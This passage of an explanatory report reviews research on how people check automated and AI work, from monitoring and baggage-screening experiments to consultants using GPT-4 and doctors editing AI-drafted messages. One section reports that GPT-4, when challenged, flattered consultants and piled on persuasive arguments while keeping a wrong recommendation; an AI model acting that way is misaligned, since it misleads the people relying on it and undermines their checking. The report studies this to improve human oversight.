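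After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. The constant conditions included one in which the automation performed poorly, so high reliability alone doesn't explain the result. People probably form a view of a machine that behaves consistently and then have little reason to revise it, whereas occasional, noticeable drops in performance give them a reason to keep checking.

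When participants only had to monitor the systems, the effect disappeared and they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They could evidently recognize a failure, but they weren't looking at the right moment when they also had to manage tracking and fuel.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. A person with several tasks has to take attention from one of them, and the task that a machine already handles is the obvious choice. The review concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. This may be because skipping a check usually frees time for other work without anything going wrong, so more practice can strengthen the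 habit.

The 1993 experiment suggests that a repairs officer with forty drafts and a ringing telephone would benefit more from an hour without the telephone than from a reminder to be careful. Even then, an officer reading for tone and spelling may have little attention left for the deadline.

### Pilots and a false fire warning

In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report an event or reported one wrongly. This gave the pilots opportunities for errors of omission and commission. One false report was of an engine fire. When the pilots later described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there.

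Such false memories are another reason not to rely on an officer's own report of having checked a letter. A clause number noted during the check is better evidence.

Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. These results give little support to the common practice of putting an employee's name on AI-generated work and expecting better checking.

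Automation bias also persisted in two-person crews in later experiments with students and professional pilots, despite improved displays and explicit training to verify what the automation was doing. However, training specifically about automation bias and the errors it causes reduced omission errors among the students. This is a partial exception to Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, but it covers only students and one type of error.

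In Skitka's experiment, students without an aid caught almost all the events that students with an aid missed, so general carelessness does not explain all these errors.

### When more automation makes failures worse

If people stop watching what a machine does for them, a machine that does more should leave them less prepared for its failures. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. Automation can take on four stages of a task, which are gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system's "degree of automation" rises as it takes on later stages or does more within a stage.

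In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize and defend the meta-analysis of 18 studies in which they tested this idea. With more automation, people and machines together performed better in routine conditions, and the people had less work. But performance was worse when the automation failed, and situational awareness was lower.

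The original experiments rarely reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked conditions from least to most automated and from worst to best performance, then calculated the rank correlation between the two orders. A correlation of 1 means the orders match perfectly, and −1 means they are opposite. More automation tended to go with better routine performance (an average correlation of 0.51), but with worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34) and lower situational awareness (−0.29). Of the eleven studies of situational awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

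The trade-off was sharpest where a system went from analyzing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that covered this shift, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, though only two of the six appear to have measured the latter. A program that highlights the relevant clauses of the tenancy agreement is still analyzing information, but one that writes "within 28 days" has already chosen what to tell the tenant.

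Most participants in these experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Contrary to the prediction, situational awareness rose with the degree of automation. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier paper that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, which would make it hard to predict control-room work from laboratory tasks.

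Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested their claim. The automation guided crews through procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, and the failure was a valve that did not close. The guidance kept working, so it could well have helped the crews deal with the valve. The experimenters measured situational awareness by asking which readings were important, but a crew that has lost track of the plant may still know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. They also did not measure routine performance and may have had too few crews to detect a difference. The operators' own ratings of being out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern.

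The first objection is the strongest, and it matters for AI drafts because an officer checking a letter is looking for errors made by the program itself, the kind of failure the nuclear experiment left out. But the reply also concedes that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and calls the question open. The lumberjack effect is well supported in simple laboratory tasks, but its size among experienced professionals is unknown.

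### How rarity changes what people find

In monitoring experiments, people look away from a reliable machine, and visual search experiments show that people also miss rare things in images they are looking at directly. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search artificial X-ray images of baggage for targets. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

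*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that trained radiologists and transportation security officers show the effect too, not just volunteers. Targets in their work can be much rarer than in most experiments. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put the share of cases that contain a target well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

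Rarity also affects each type of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A checker may therefore become good at finding an AI system's common mistakes, such as wrong repair deadlines that might turn up every week, but remain poor at finding rare ones, such as an ignored carbon monoxide alarm that might turn up once a year.

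### The moving threshold

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, helps explain these misses. It distinguishes between how well a person can tell targets from harmless items and how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target.

Suppose a screener forms an impression of how suspicious each bag looks, and that this impression can be expressed as a number. Harmless bags average 0 and bags with a weapon average 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. The screener stops every bag that scores above a threshold, k. Then:

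Share of weapons missed = Φ(k − 3)

Share of harmless bags stopped = 1 − Φ(k)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table compares three thresholds when 10 of 1,000 bags contain a weapon.

| Threshold k | Share of weapons missed | Weapons missed | Harmless bags stopped | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.7 | 66 | 67 |
| 2.5 | 31% | 3.1 | 6 | 9 |
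| 3.0 | 50% | 5.0 | 1 | 6 |

The invented figures for the first two thresholds are close to Wolfe's miss rates. The screener's eyesight and knowledge are the same in every row, and only the threshold differs.

If half the bags contained weapons, a threshold of 1.5 would produce the fewest errors. With one weapon per hundred bags, a threshold of about 3.0 produces the fewest errors, but the screener misses half the weapons. A screener who raises the threshold as weapons become rarer therefore makes fewer mistakes overall, and may feel that the work is going well. But raising it from 1.5 to 2.5 avoids 60 needless searches and misses 2.4 more weapons, which is about 25 searches avoided for each additional weapon missed. That is worthwhile only if missing a weapon is less than 25 times as bad as searching a harmless bag.

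Evidence from baggage searches fits this account. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rarer, people find fewer of them but raise fewer false alarms, as they would with a higher threshold. They also answer "nothing there" faster and look at fewer objects in each image, so they miss some targets because they stop searching too soon. An officer who has found nothing wrong in thirty letters may likewise stop reading the thirty-first tenant's email before reaching the sentence about the alarm.

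Deciding to be more careful does not help much. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* says that people have little voluntary control over their tendency to miss rare targets, and estimates that this tendency may account for about half of the cancers that breast screening misses.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several other remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. Asking people which item looked most like a target, instead of whether a target was present, did remove the effect. This is impractical at an airport because it singles out something in every bag. The effect also returned when other researchers added a second question,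 asking whether the chosen item really was a target.

The first question might be more practical for letters, since looking up one sentence takes less work than opening a suitcase. An officer could pick the claim in each draft that is most likely to be wrong and check it against the agreement. This suggestion extrapolates from simple shapes to prose, and the check would not reveal facts that the draft leaves out.

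### Adding known targets

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets. Only one increased detection. In that attempt, the researchers inserted short bursts of images in which targets were common, and told people whether they had been right on these images. False alarms also rose.

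Becker and colleagues tested a version that scatters the known targets through the ordinary work. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one condition, they mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and circled the T after the student answered. This improved detection in the ordinary displays about as much as a single burst of extra displays did. False alarms remained very rare.

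The benefit depended on which targets the researchers added. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O. When all the extra targets were of one kind, students got better at finding that kind but not the other. In a version with eye tracking, students looked first at items that resembled the target they had been seeing most often. The extra targets did not make them examine more items before giving up.

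The gains were moderate. In the fourth experiment, the students' detection rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the more common added target and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the less common one, though the second difference could be due to chance. The added targets helped even when students received no feedback on them, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from believing that targets are common. The researchers still recommend feedback, because a person who overlooks an added target and never learns of it has no reason to think that targets are common.

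### Threat image projection at airports

Airports in many countries already use a similar method, called threat image projection. The system inserts a fictional weapon, such as a gun or an explosive, into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the image was artificial. Supervisors can use the results to track each screener's performance. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below the required standard must take remedial training.

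Becker and colleagues cite research that found threat detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that did not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. This is encouraging, but airports that adopt such a system may differ in other ways, such as training or management. Detailed performance data are classified, so outsiders cannot easily tell which images work best or how often they should appear.

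The experiments with T and O suggest that a library full of handgun images may do little to help screeners detect an unusual explosive, because weapons vary greatly in appearance. People might learn to look for weapons as a category, but Becker and colleagues say that this needs further research.

Screening known targets also takes time that could be used in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets into a breast screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

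### What seeding AI drafts would require

A seeded error is one placed in the work on purpose to test or train the checker. The housing association could change "three days" to "28 days" in a draft and see whether the officer notices. Missing an airport's fictional gun harms nobody because the gun is only in the image, but a wrong deadline in a real letter could reach a tenant. It would be safer to put the errors in extra drafts, based on closed cases, that are mixed in with the real ones but that the system never sends.

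The number of extra drafts need not be large. In the earlier example, the better drafting system made errors in 20 of 1,000 letters and the officer caught four of them. Adding 89 faulty drafts would raise the share of letters with an error from 2% to 10%. At three minutes each, they would take about four and a half hours to read. If the catch rate for real errors rose by eight percentage points, roughly the gain for the more common added target in Becker's fourth experiment, the officer would catch 1.6 more of them. Each additional error caught would take under three hours of reading, compared with twelve and a half hours per error in ordinary checking. A gain found in searches for letter shapes may not carry over to tenancy letters, but even a small improvement could justify the reading time, though preparing the drafts would take further work.

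Seeding would also let the association measure the catch rate, which it needs to estimate how many errors escape. If the officer catches 20% of the seeded errors and finds four real ones, the batch probably contained about 20 real errors, and about 16 of them have gone out. This works only if the seeded errors are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are easier, the association will think its checking is better than it is.

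Making realistic errors is therefore the main difficulty. Somebody has to collect mistakes that the drafting system has made, and update the collection whenever the system changes. A collection of mostly wrong deadlines would probably teach the officer to look mainly at deadlines. The collection should also include drafts that leave out something important, such as the alarm. Omissions may be the hardest errors to train for, because nothing visible in the draft draws the reader's attention to them.

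The association would also need to count false corrections. An officer who expects an error in every tenth letter may start changing correct sentences, much as false alarms rose in Wolfe's experiment with bursts of targets.

Researchers have used seeded defects in a study of programmers supervising a coding agent. Using such defects to measure what people catch is simpler than showing that regular exposure to them improves checking. To show that, researchers would have to compare checkers who receive seeded drafts with checkers who do not, and score both groups only on errors the AI made itself.

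## Management consultants using GPT-4, and the choice between augmenting and automating work

Unlike a baggage screener, who decides whether a weapon is present, a consultant who asks a chatbot for business advice has to judge an argument, which may read equally well whether it is right or wrong. In May and June 2023, 758 junior consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy, took part in an experiment on this kind of work. They used GPT-4, then the most capable model available, so the findings about what the AI could do are now out of date, but the findings about what the consultants did with its answers are less dated.

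### A shoe and a clothing company

Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave about half of the consultants the creative task of inventing a shoe for an underserved market and planning its launch in 18 steps, from a list of ten ideas to a press release. The other half got a business case about Kleding, a fictional clothing company with three brands, and had to tell its chief executive which brand to invest in, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked sufficient on its own, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers tested the case beforehand to make sure that GPT-4 would get it wrong when given the instructions and the files.

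For each task, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after brief training. The results counted toward bonuses, so the consultants had a reason to try.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Clothing case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
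| Clothing case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Clothing case: coherence of the argument, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 made consultants better and faster at designing a shoe, and those who started out weaker gained the most. On the clothing case, consultants using GPT-4 worked faster but were wrong more often. Graders who had not been told the right answer found the arguments written with GPT-4 more coherent, even among wrong recommendations.

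Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this pattern a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that the AI can do some tasks but not others that look equally hard to a person. They chose the clothing case because GPT-4 failed at it, so the result cannot show how often consultants meet such cases in their work. Most consultants with GPT-4 still got the case right, about 71% of those without training and 60% of those with it. Since GPT-4's first answer was wrong, these figures are roughly the shares who caught the error.

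On the shoe task, consultants had more reason to leave the draft alone. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) found that each 10% of divergence from GPT-4's draft went with a drop of about 17 percentile points in a submission's quality ranking. This is only a correlation, and consultants may have rewritten more when the draft was poor, but it offers no evidence that their editing helped. Copying had a drawback that individual scores don't capture, because the ideas of consultants with GPT-4 were 41% less diverse than those of consultants without it. A firm choosing among a hundred proposals would therefore have had less variety to choose from.

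### What the training covered

The training lasted about half an hour. Consultants learned good practices for using GPT-4, saw them applied to a sample task, and then tried them on a task they had just completed without AI. Those preparing for the clothing case also learned about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for problem solving, through an example of it failing at reasoning and a caution against relying on it heavily.

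Consultants who had GPT-4 and the training still did worse than those who had GPT-4 alone, by about 11 percentage points. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Given the size of the groups, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of more than 20 points to a gain of about one. The training may not have done harm, but it is unlikely to have protected people much.

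Candelon and colleagues wondered whether the training had made people overconfident but did not measure this. The other results suggest that the training may simply have helped people get more out of GPT-4 on both tasks. Trained consultants wrote slightly better shoe proposals than untrained ones. On the clothing case, they finished about five minutes sooner and wrote more coherent arguments.

Even a consultant who knew that GPT-4 can fail at reasoning had to return to the interview notes and look for anything that contradicted the spreadsheet to find where it had failed in a particular case. The students in Skitka's flight simulation likewise remembered the warning about their aid but followed its wrong instructions anyway. Practice in comparing an answer with its sources might help more than a warning, which is relevant to the later trials of AI-literacy training for doctors.

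### Asking GPT-4 to check itself

Some consultants tried to check GPT-4's recommendation by questioning GPT-4. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who did this while working on a case about a fictional company's clothing brands. The researchers, who included Kate Kellogg of MIT and Steven Randazzo of Harvard, logged 4,339 prompts and classified the replies.

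When a consultant asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation, it typically produced more supporting figures. If the consultant objected, the replies became apologetic and flattering, with phrases such as "You are correct in your assessment", but the recommendation stayed the same. After further objections, the replies used a wider mix of calculations, claims to credibility and friendly assurances. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

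Downes, a commentator on the study, objects that it used the GPT-4 of 2023 and doubts that the case has a correct answer. That doubt is weaker if the main experiment used the same case, since 84.5% of consultants without AI in that experiment reached the answer the researchers had marked as correct. The objection about the model is fair, because newer models may respond differently to a challenge. But a model that gave way whenever a user objected would be no better as a check, because its answer would depend on the user's persistence rather than the evidence.

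The researchers recommend checking facts against sources outside the chat, which for these consultants were the spreadsheet and the interviews. They also suggest using separate AI systems to criticize the first one's output, which could help if those systems don't make the same mistakes.

### How much the consultants handed over

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarizes a related analysis of how consultants divided the work with GPT-4. The analysis covers 244 consultants and nearly 5,000 interactions, according to the researchers' article in Fortune (2026). The two GPT-4 groups in the clothing case together also had 244 members, so the analysis appears to examine the 2023 sessions more closely.

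About 60% of the consultants, whom the researchers call "cyborgs", worked back and forth with GPT-4 throughout. Another 14%, the "centaurs", did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for limited help. One, for example, asked it how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. The remaining 27%, the "self-automators", pasted all the material into one or two prompts and used the output. Of these, 44% submitted GPT-4's answer unchanged, or about one in eight of all the consultants.

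Centaurs used GPT-4 to augment their work, while self-automators used it to automate theirs and hardly supervised it. Centaurs gave the most accurate recommendations. They had chosen to work this way, so they may have been better analysts to begin with, and the study does not show that self-automators would improve by imitating them. Still, anyone who does the analysis has to read the interviews, which contained the decisive details.

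### Recruiters with better and worse AI

People can reasonably hand more work to a better system. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a mathematical model of this choice and tested it on professional recruiters.

In the model, an AI gives each job candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1. Let p be the share of candidates who are good and a the AI's precision, where a = 1 means that the score is worthless. After seeing the score, the recruiter can estimate the probability that the candidate is good:

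P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

Checking the candidate personally takes the recruiter an effort of C, on a scale where a correct decision has a value of 1. In the model, a check always reveals the truth. The recruiter therefore checks only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C, and otherwise follows the AI. A more precise AI pushes more probabilities toward 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer candidates.

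The table works through an example in which half the candidates are good and C is 0.1.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates left unchecked | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Moving from the 75% system to the 85% one increases errors because the recruiter reduces their checking faster than the AI improves. This is reasonable for the recruiter, who values the saved effort more than avoiding the extra mistakes, but the employer sees only the mistakes. Paying recruiters more for accuracy would narrow this conflict of interest, and Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might help.

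In the experiment, 181 recruiters each judged from 44 job applications whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked without AI or with an AI that was 75%, 85% or 100% accurate. Those with AI knew roughly how accurate it was. All the recruiters practiced on 12 applications with feedback before the 32 that counted.

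Recruiters spent about 30 seconds on each application with the 75% AI, about 19 seconds with the 85% AI, and 20 seconds with no AI. The better AI therefore did not noticeably reduce the time they spent. The weaker AI increased it, perhaps because recruiters had to reconcile its advice with their own impression.

The extra effort had little visible effect on the recruiters' decisions. They were right about 75% of the time with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one, a difference that could easily be chance. On a second measure, which also counted how confident they were in each decision, recruiters with the weaker AI scored higher, but the difference was at the edge of statistical significance. The experiment supports the idea that people spend less time when they have better AI, but it is weak evidence that they make worse decisions.

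Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. He also points out that the instructions said one system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. This wording may have affected people as much as the accuracy figures did.

### The case for removing the reviewer

Collins draws a different lesson from the experiment, arguing that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert. The better AI was right 85% of the time by itself, but recruiters who reviewed its advice made the right decision only 74% of the time.

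The results from the group with the perfect AI support him. Participants were told in their instructions that its recommendations had been correct in more than 99% of cases, yet they followed only about 85% of them. Because the AI was always right, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one every time they disagreed with it.

When a decision is yes-or-no, a reviewer improves on the AI's accuracy only if more than half of their overrides are right, because overriding a wrong recommendation gains one correct decision and overriding a right one loses one. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI followed it about 74% of the time. Together with their accuracy, this implies that they overrode 26 of every 100 recommendations, and that the AI had been wrong in about 8 of those cases and right in 18. That is better than overriding at random, which would be right 15% of the time, but far below the half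 needed to improve on the AI.

These are rough figures from regression estimates. The same calculation for the 75% AI implies that recruiters caught almost all of its errors, which is hard to believe, since they were right 72% of the time on their own.

Collins's argument is strong when somebody can measure the AI's accuracy, as Dell'Acqua could, but employers rarely learn how good the applicants they rejected would have been. An organization that removes its reviewers still needs people to check a sample of decisions, or it won't notice when the AI gets worse. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy could still be worth keeping if they reliably catch the most harmful mistakes.

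### The case for augmentation

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made a broader argument for augmentation in *The Turing Trap* (2022). He objects to treating the imitation of human abilities as the main goal of AI. He argues that workers lose bargaining power when machines replace them, and that wealth and political influence pass to those who control the machines. In his view, people remain indispensable and can claim a share of the gains if machines let them do new things instead.

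Brynjolfsson also thinks augmentation can create more value than automation in the long run. If the ancient Greeks had automated every job of their time, they would have had very cheap pottery and tunics, but their living standards would still have been far below ours, which depend on goods and services that nobody could produce then. He believes engineers, executives and governments have too much incentive to automate, partly because the US tax system favors income from capital over income from work.

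This does not refute Collins, because reviewing the AI's work can give a recruiter more bargaining power even if it makes the results less accurate. But it does mean that augmentation has to involve more than having a person approve the AI's decisions. That person has little bargaining power, since the employer could drop the approval step and lose nothing.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (2021), the management scholars Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski question whether firms can make a lasting choice between automation and augmentation, arguing that the two depend on each other. A company that wants to automate the screening of applicants first needs experts to work with the system and teach it what a good applicant looks like. The company may let the system run alone once it works, but needs the experts again when the job changes. Automating one task also changes neighboring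 tasks that people still do.

They warn that a firm that only automates may lose the expertise it would need to change course. If the housing association automated its routine letters and later rewrote its tenancy agreement, it would need an officer who still knew the repair rules well enough to notice that the letters were out of date. The warning extends Bainbridge's worry about skill to a whole organization. It is a reason to keep some people practiced in the task, though not necessarily to have them review every letter.

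### Two benchmarks for a human-AI pair

Much of the disagreement about human review comes from using different benchmarks. One compares a person using AI with the person alone. The other compares them with either the person or the AI alone, whichever does better. Recruiters using the AI that was 85% accurate got 74% correct, against 72% without AI, although that gain could be chance. Their score was still far below the AI's own 85%.

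The first benchmark suits a task that a person must do, either because the law requires it or because the AI cannot do it alone, and the second suits a task that an organization could automate fully. A vendor can truthfully report that its product makes workers more accurate even when the product is more accurate on its own than with those workers.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, applied both benchmarks to 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people performed alone, how AI performed alone and how the two performed together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

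Human-AI pairs fell short on decisions, such as classifying an image or making a forecast, where they performed 0.27 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone. When creating content, they performed 0.19 standard deviations above it, but that gain was not statistically significant. Only about a tenth of the results concerned creation, so the difference between the two kinds of task is better established than the gain.

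When people were more accurate than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was more accurate, adding people made the result worse. This makes sense because people who are better at a task are more likely to be right when they override the AI. Yang and Ma (2026) add in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* that people often cannot tell when a question has moved beyond their competence into a neighboring field.

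The clothing case is an exception to this pattern. Consultants were much better at it than GPT-4, yet adding GPT-4 lowered their accuracy, so the pair failed even the first benchmark. The researchers had designed the case to mislead the AI, which makes it an extreme example. GPT-4 gave a complete and well-argued memo, whereas many systems in the meta-analysis gave only a label or a score. A written argument may be harder to reject than a label, but the researchers did not compare the two.

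The averages also leave out some ways of dividing work. In most of these experiments, a person saw the AI's advice on every case and then made the decision. An employer could instead let the AI decide the cases where it is reliable and send the rest to someone who hasn't seen its answer.

### What has held up since 2023

The gain on creative work has the most support. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had people with footwear design experience regrade the 2023 shoe proposals, and the improvement from GPT-4 was slightly larger than in the original grading. This confirms the scoring but involved no new consultants. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), an experiment by some of the same researchers, tested 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. Individuals with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it.

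There is much less evidence for the loss on the clothing case. The 2026 publication still relies on that one case and on GPT-4, and so do the analyses of how consultants questioned the model and how much work they handed over to it. The researchers note that a new model can bring any task within the frontier. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4 and might well solve this case on the first attempt.

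Some weaknesses in models' business advice have lasted longer. Fortune (2026) reported on a study, led by Esade Business School in Barcelona, that asked several language models for guidance on a workplace issue. The models tended to recommend fashionable ideas instead of what best suited the scenario, which the researchers call "trendslop". The clothing case also depended on details specific to one company. But the Esade study tested models alone, so it doesn't show whether a manager would have noticed the problem.

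Later work at BCG gave generalist consultants data-science tasks that they could not fully automate. With generative AI, they reached 86% of the data scientists' benchmark on a coding task, an improvement of 49 percentage points. The AI let them do something new, which is augmentation in Brynjolfsson's sense. It also left them responsible for checking code that most of them could not have written, so their own knowledge was a poor safeguard.

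People now often delegate whole tasks to AI, though the trend has not been steady. Anthropic's Economic Index classifies samples of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Users delegated a task with little back-and-forth in 27% of conversations around the start of 2025 and 39% that August. By November 2025, however, 52% of conversations showed some form of augmentation and 45% some form of automation. Among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, the August figure for automation was 77%. These figures cover only one company's users and describe how they gave instructions, not whether anyone checked the output.

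Newer experiments have begun to test how people check AI work, including a 2026 study of 416 people who rated AI answers. The consultants' results suggest that such experiments need to measure whether the final answer is correct as well as how well it is written. Graders gave higher marks for coherence to the group that was wrong most often, so scoring only the quality of the finished memo would have made the training look successful.

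## Doctors editing AI-drafted patient messages and discharge papers

Unlike the consultants, who asked GPT-4 for advice, many doctors now get AI drafts without asking for them. When a patient writes through an online portal, the doctor opens the message and finds an AI-drafted reply, which they can edit, send or ignore. The task closely resembles the repairs officer's, except that the checker is a trained expert with the patient's medical record at hand. More than 100 health systems use AI this way, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

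### Four planted errors

Joshua Biro and colleagues tested this kind of checking in a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes how 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. They edited each reply as they saw fit and sent it in the simulation. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. One misspelled the name of a medication, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one attributed the symptoms of a dangerous diabetes complication to a stomach bug.

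On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts without editing them. Afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

In the diabetes case, the message described a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses, and only five physicians flagged the problem. Both conditions can cause vomiting and stomach pain, but a virus does not explain the great thirst and frequent urination typical of ketoacidosis. A physician could have found the error by asking whether a stomach virus accounted for every symptom in the message. Checking the draft's statements one by one might not have revealed it, because each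 could be true of stomach viruses. Doctors also follow wrong diagnoses that an AI states openly, but this friendly draft assumed its diagnosis without stating it.

Catching the other errors required different sources. The patient's medication list would have exposed the misspelled drug. The physician could catch the faulty vaccination advice only by knowing or looking up the current recommendation, since neither the message nor the record would have helped.

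Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians grew less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That fits the monitoring experiments, but this study could not test it because all the physicians received the same share of faulty drafts. They also all worked from drafts, so the study does not show how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis when writing a reply themselves. They may have taken less care with fictitious patients than with real ones. But more than one draft in five was faulty, and the prevalence effect suggests that physicians would miss a larger share of errors if errors were rarer.

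### Errors that editors remove and errors they leave

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted on medRxiv in October 2026, reports a randomized trial with real patients in a children's emergency department. The trial split 153 children into two groups. Staff prepared one group's discharge papers from the usual template. For the other group, an AI model running on the hospital's own computers wrote drafts, which clinicians then edited. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI-drafted papers.

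Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 claims the model had added without support from the child's record, but corrected only 6 of the 22 medical abbreviations it had expanded incorrectly. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few errors of each kind.

Suppose a child's notes contain "RTA", which could mean a road traffic accident or renal tubular acidosis, a kidney disorder. If the draft says the child has a history of renal tubular acidosis, the doctor sees a real condition, correctly spelled, where they expect medical history. The draft doesn't include the abbreviation, so nothing in it shows that the expansion was a guess. A doctor who remembers seeing "RTA" in the notes may even think the notes confirm the diagnosis.

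An unsupported addition is easier to notice. If a draft says that the child's parents reported a penicillin allergy, a doctor who talked to the parents may not remember them mentioning one. The wrong expansion is harder to notice because it replaces a correct item with a similar one. The trial did not test this explanation, but it would also apply to the housing association's "28 days", which replaces another deadline in a sentence that needs one.

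The reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential, so the remaining errors were mostly or entirely minor. The sample was too small to show that serious errors are very rare. Even if one in thirty AI-drafted records contained a serious error, a sample of 58 would include none about one time in seven. The drafts brought no clear benefit to families, who understood the child's care about equally well in both groups.

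### Why edit counts do not measure checking

Clinicians edited 83% of the drafts but corrected 24 of the 44 errors of the two kinds (55%), and they caught 27% of the wrong abbreviations. A hospital manager who saw only the edit rate might wrongly conclude that they were checking carefully, because a clinician can soften the tone or shorten a paragraph without comparing the text with the record.

Biro's simulation shows the same problem. For each faulty draft, at least 13 physicians missed the error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four changed something but left the error in place.

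A low number of edits is just as hard to interpret, because it may mean that the draft was good or that nobody read it closely. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, tried an AI tool on 100 admissions. The tool drafted the hospital course, the part of the discharge papers that recounts a patient's treatment. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that residents, who are doctors in training, edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of those written by physicians. That result alone would have made the AI drafts look better, but the senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones.

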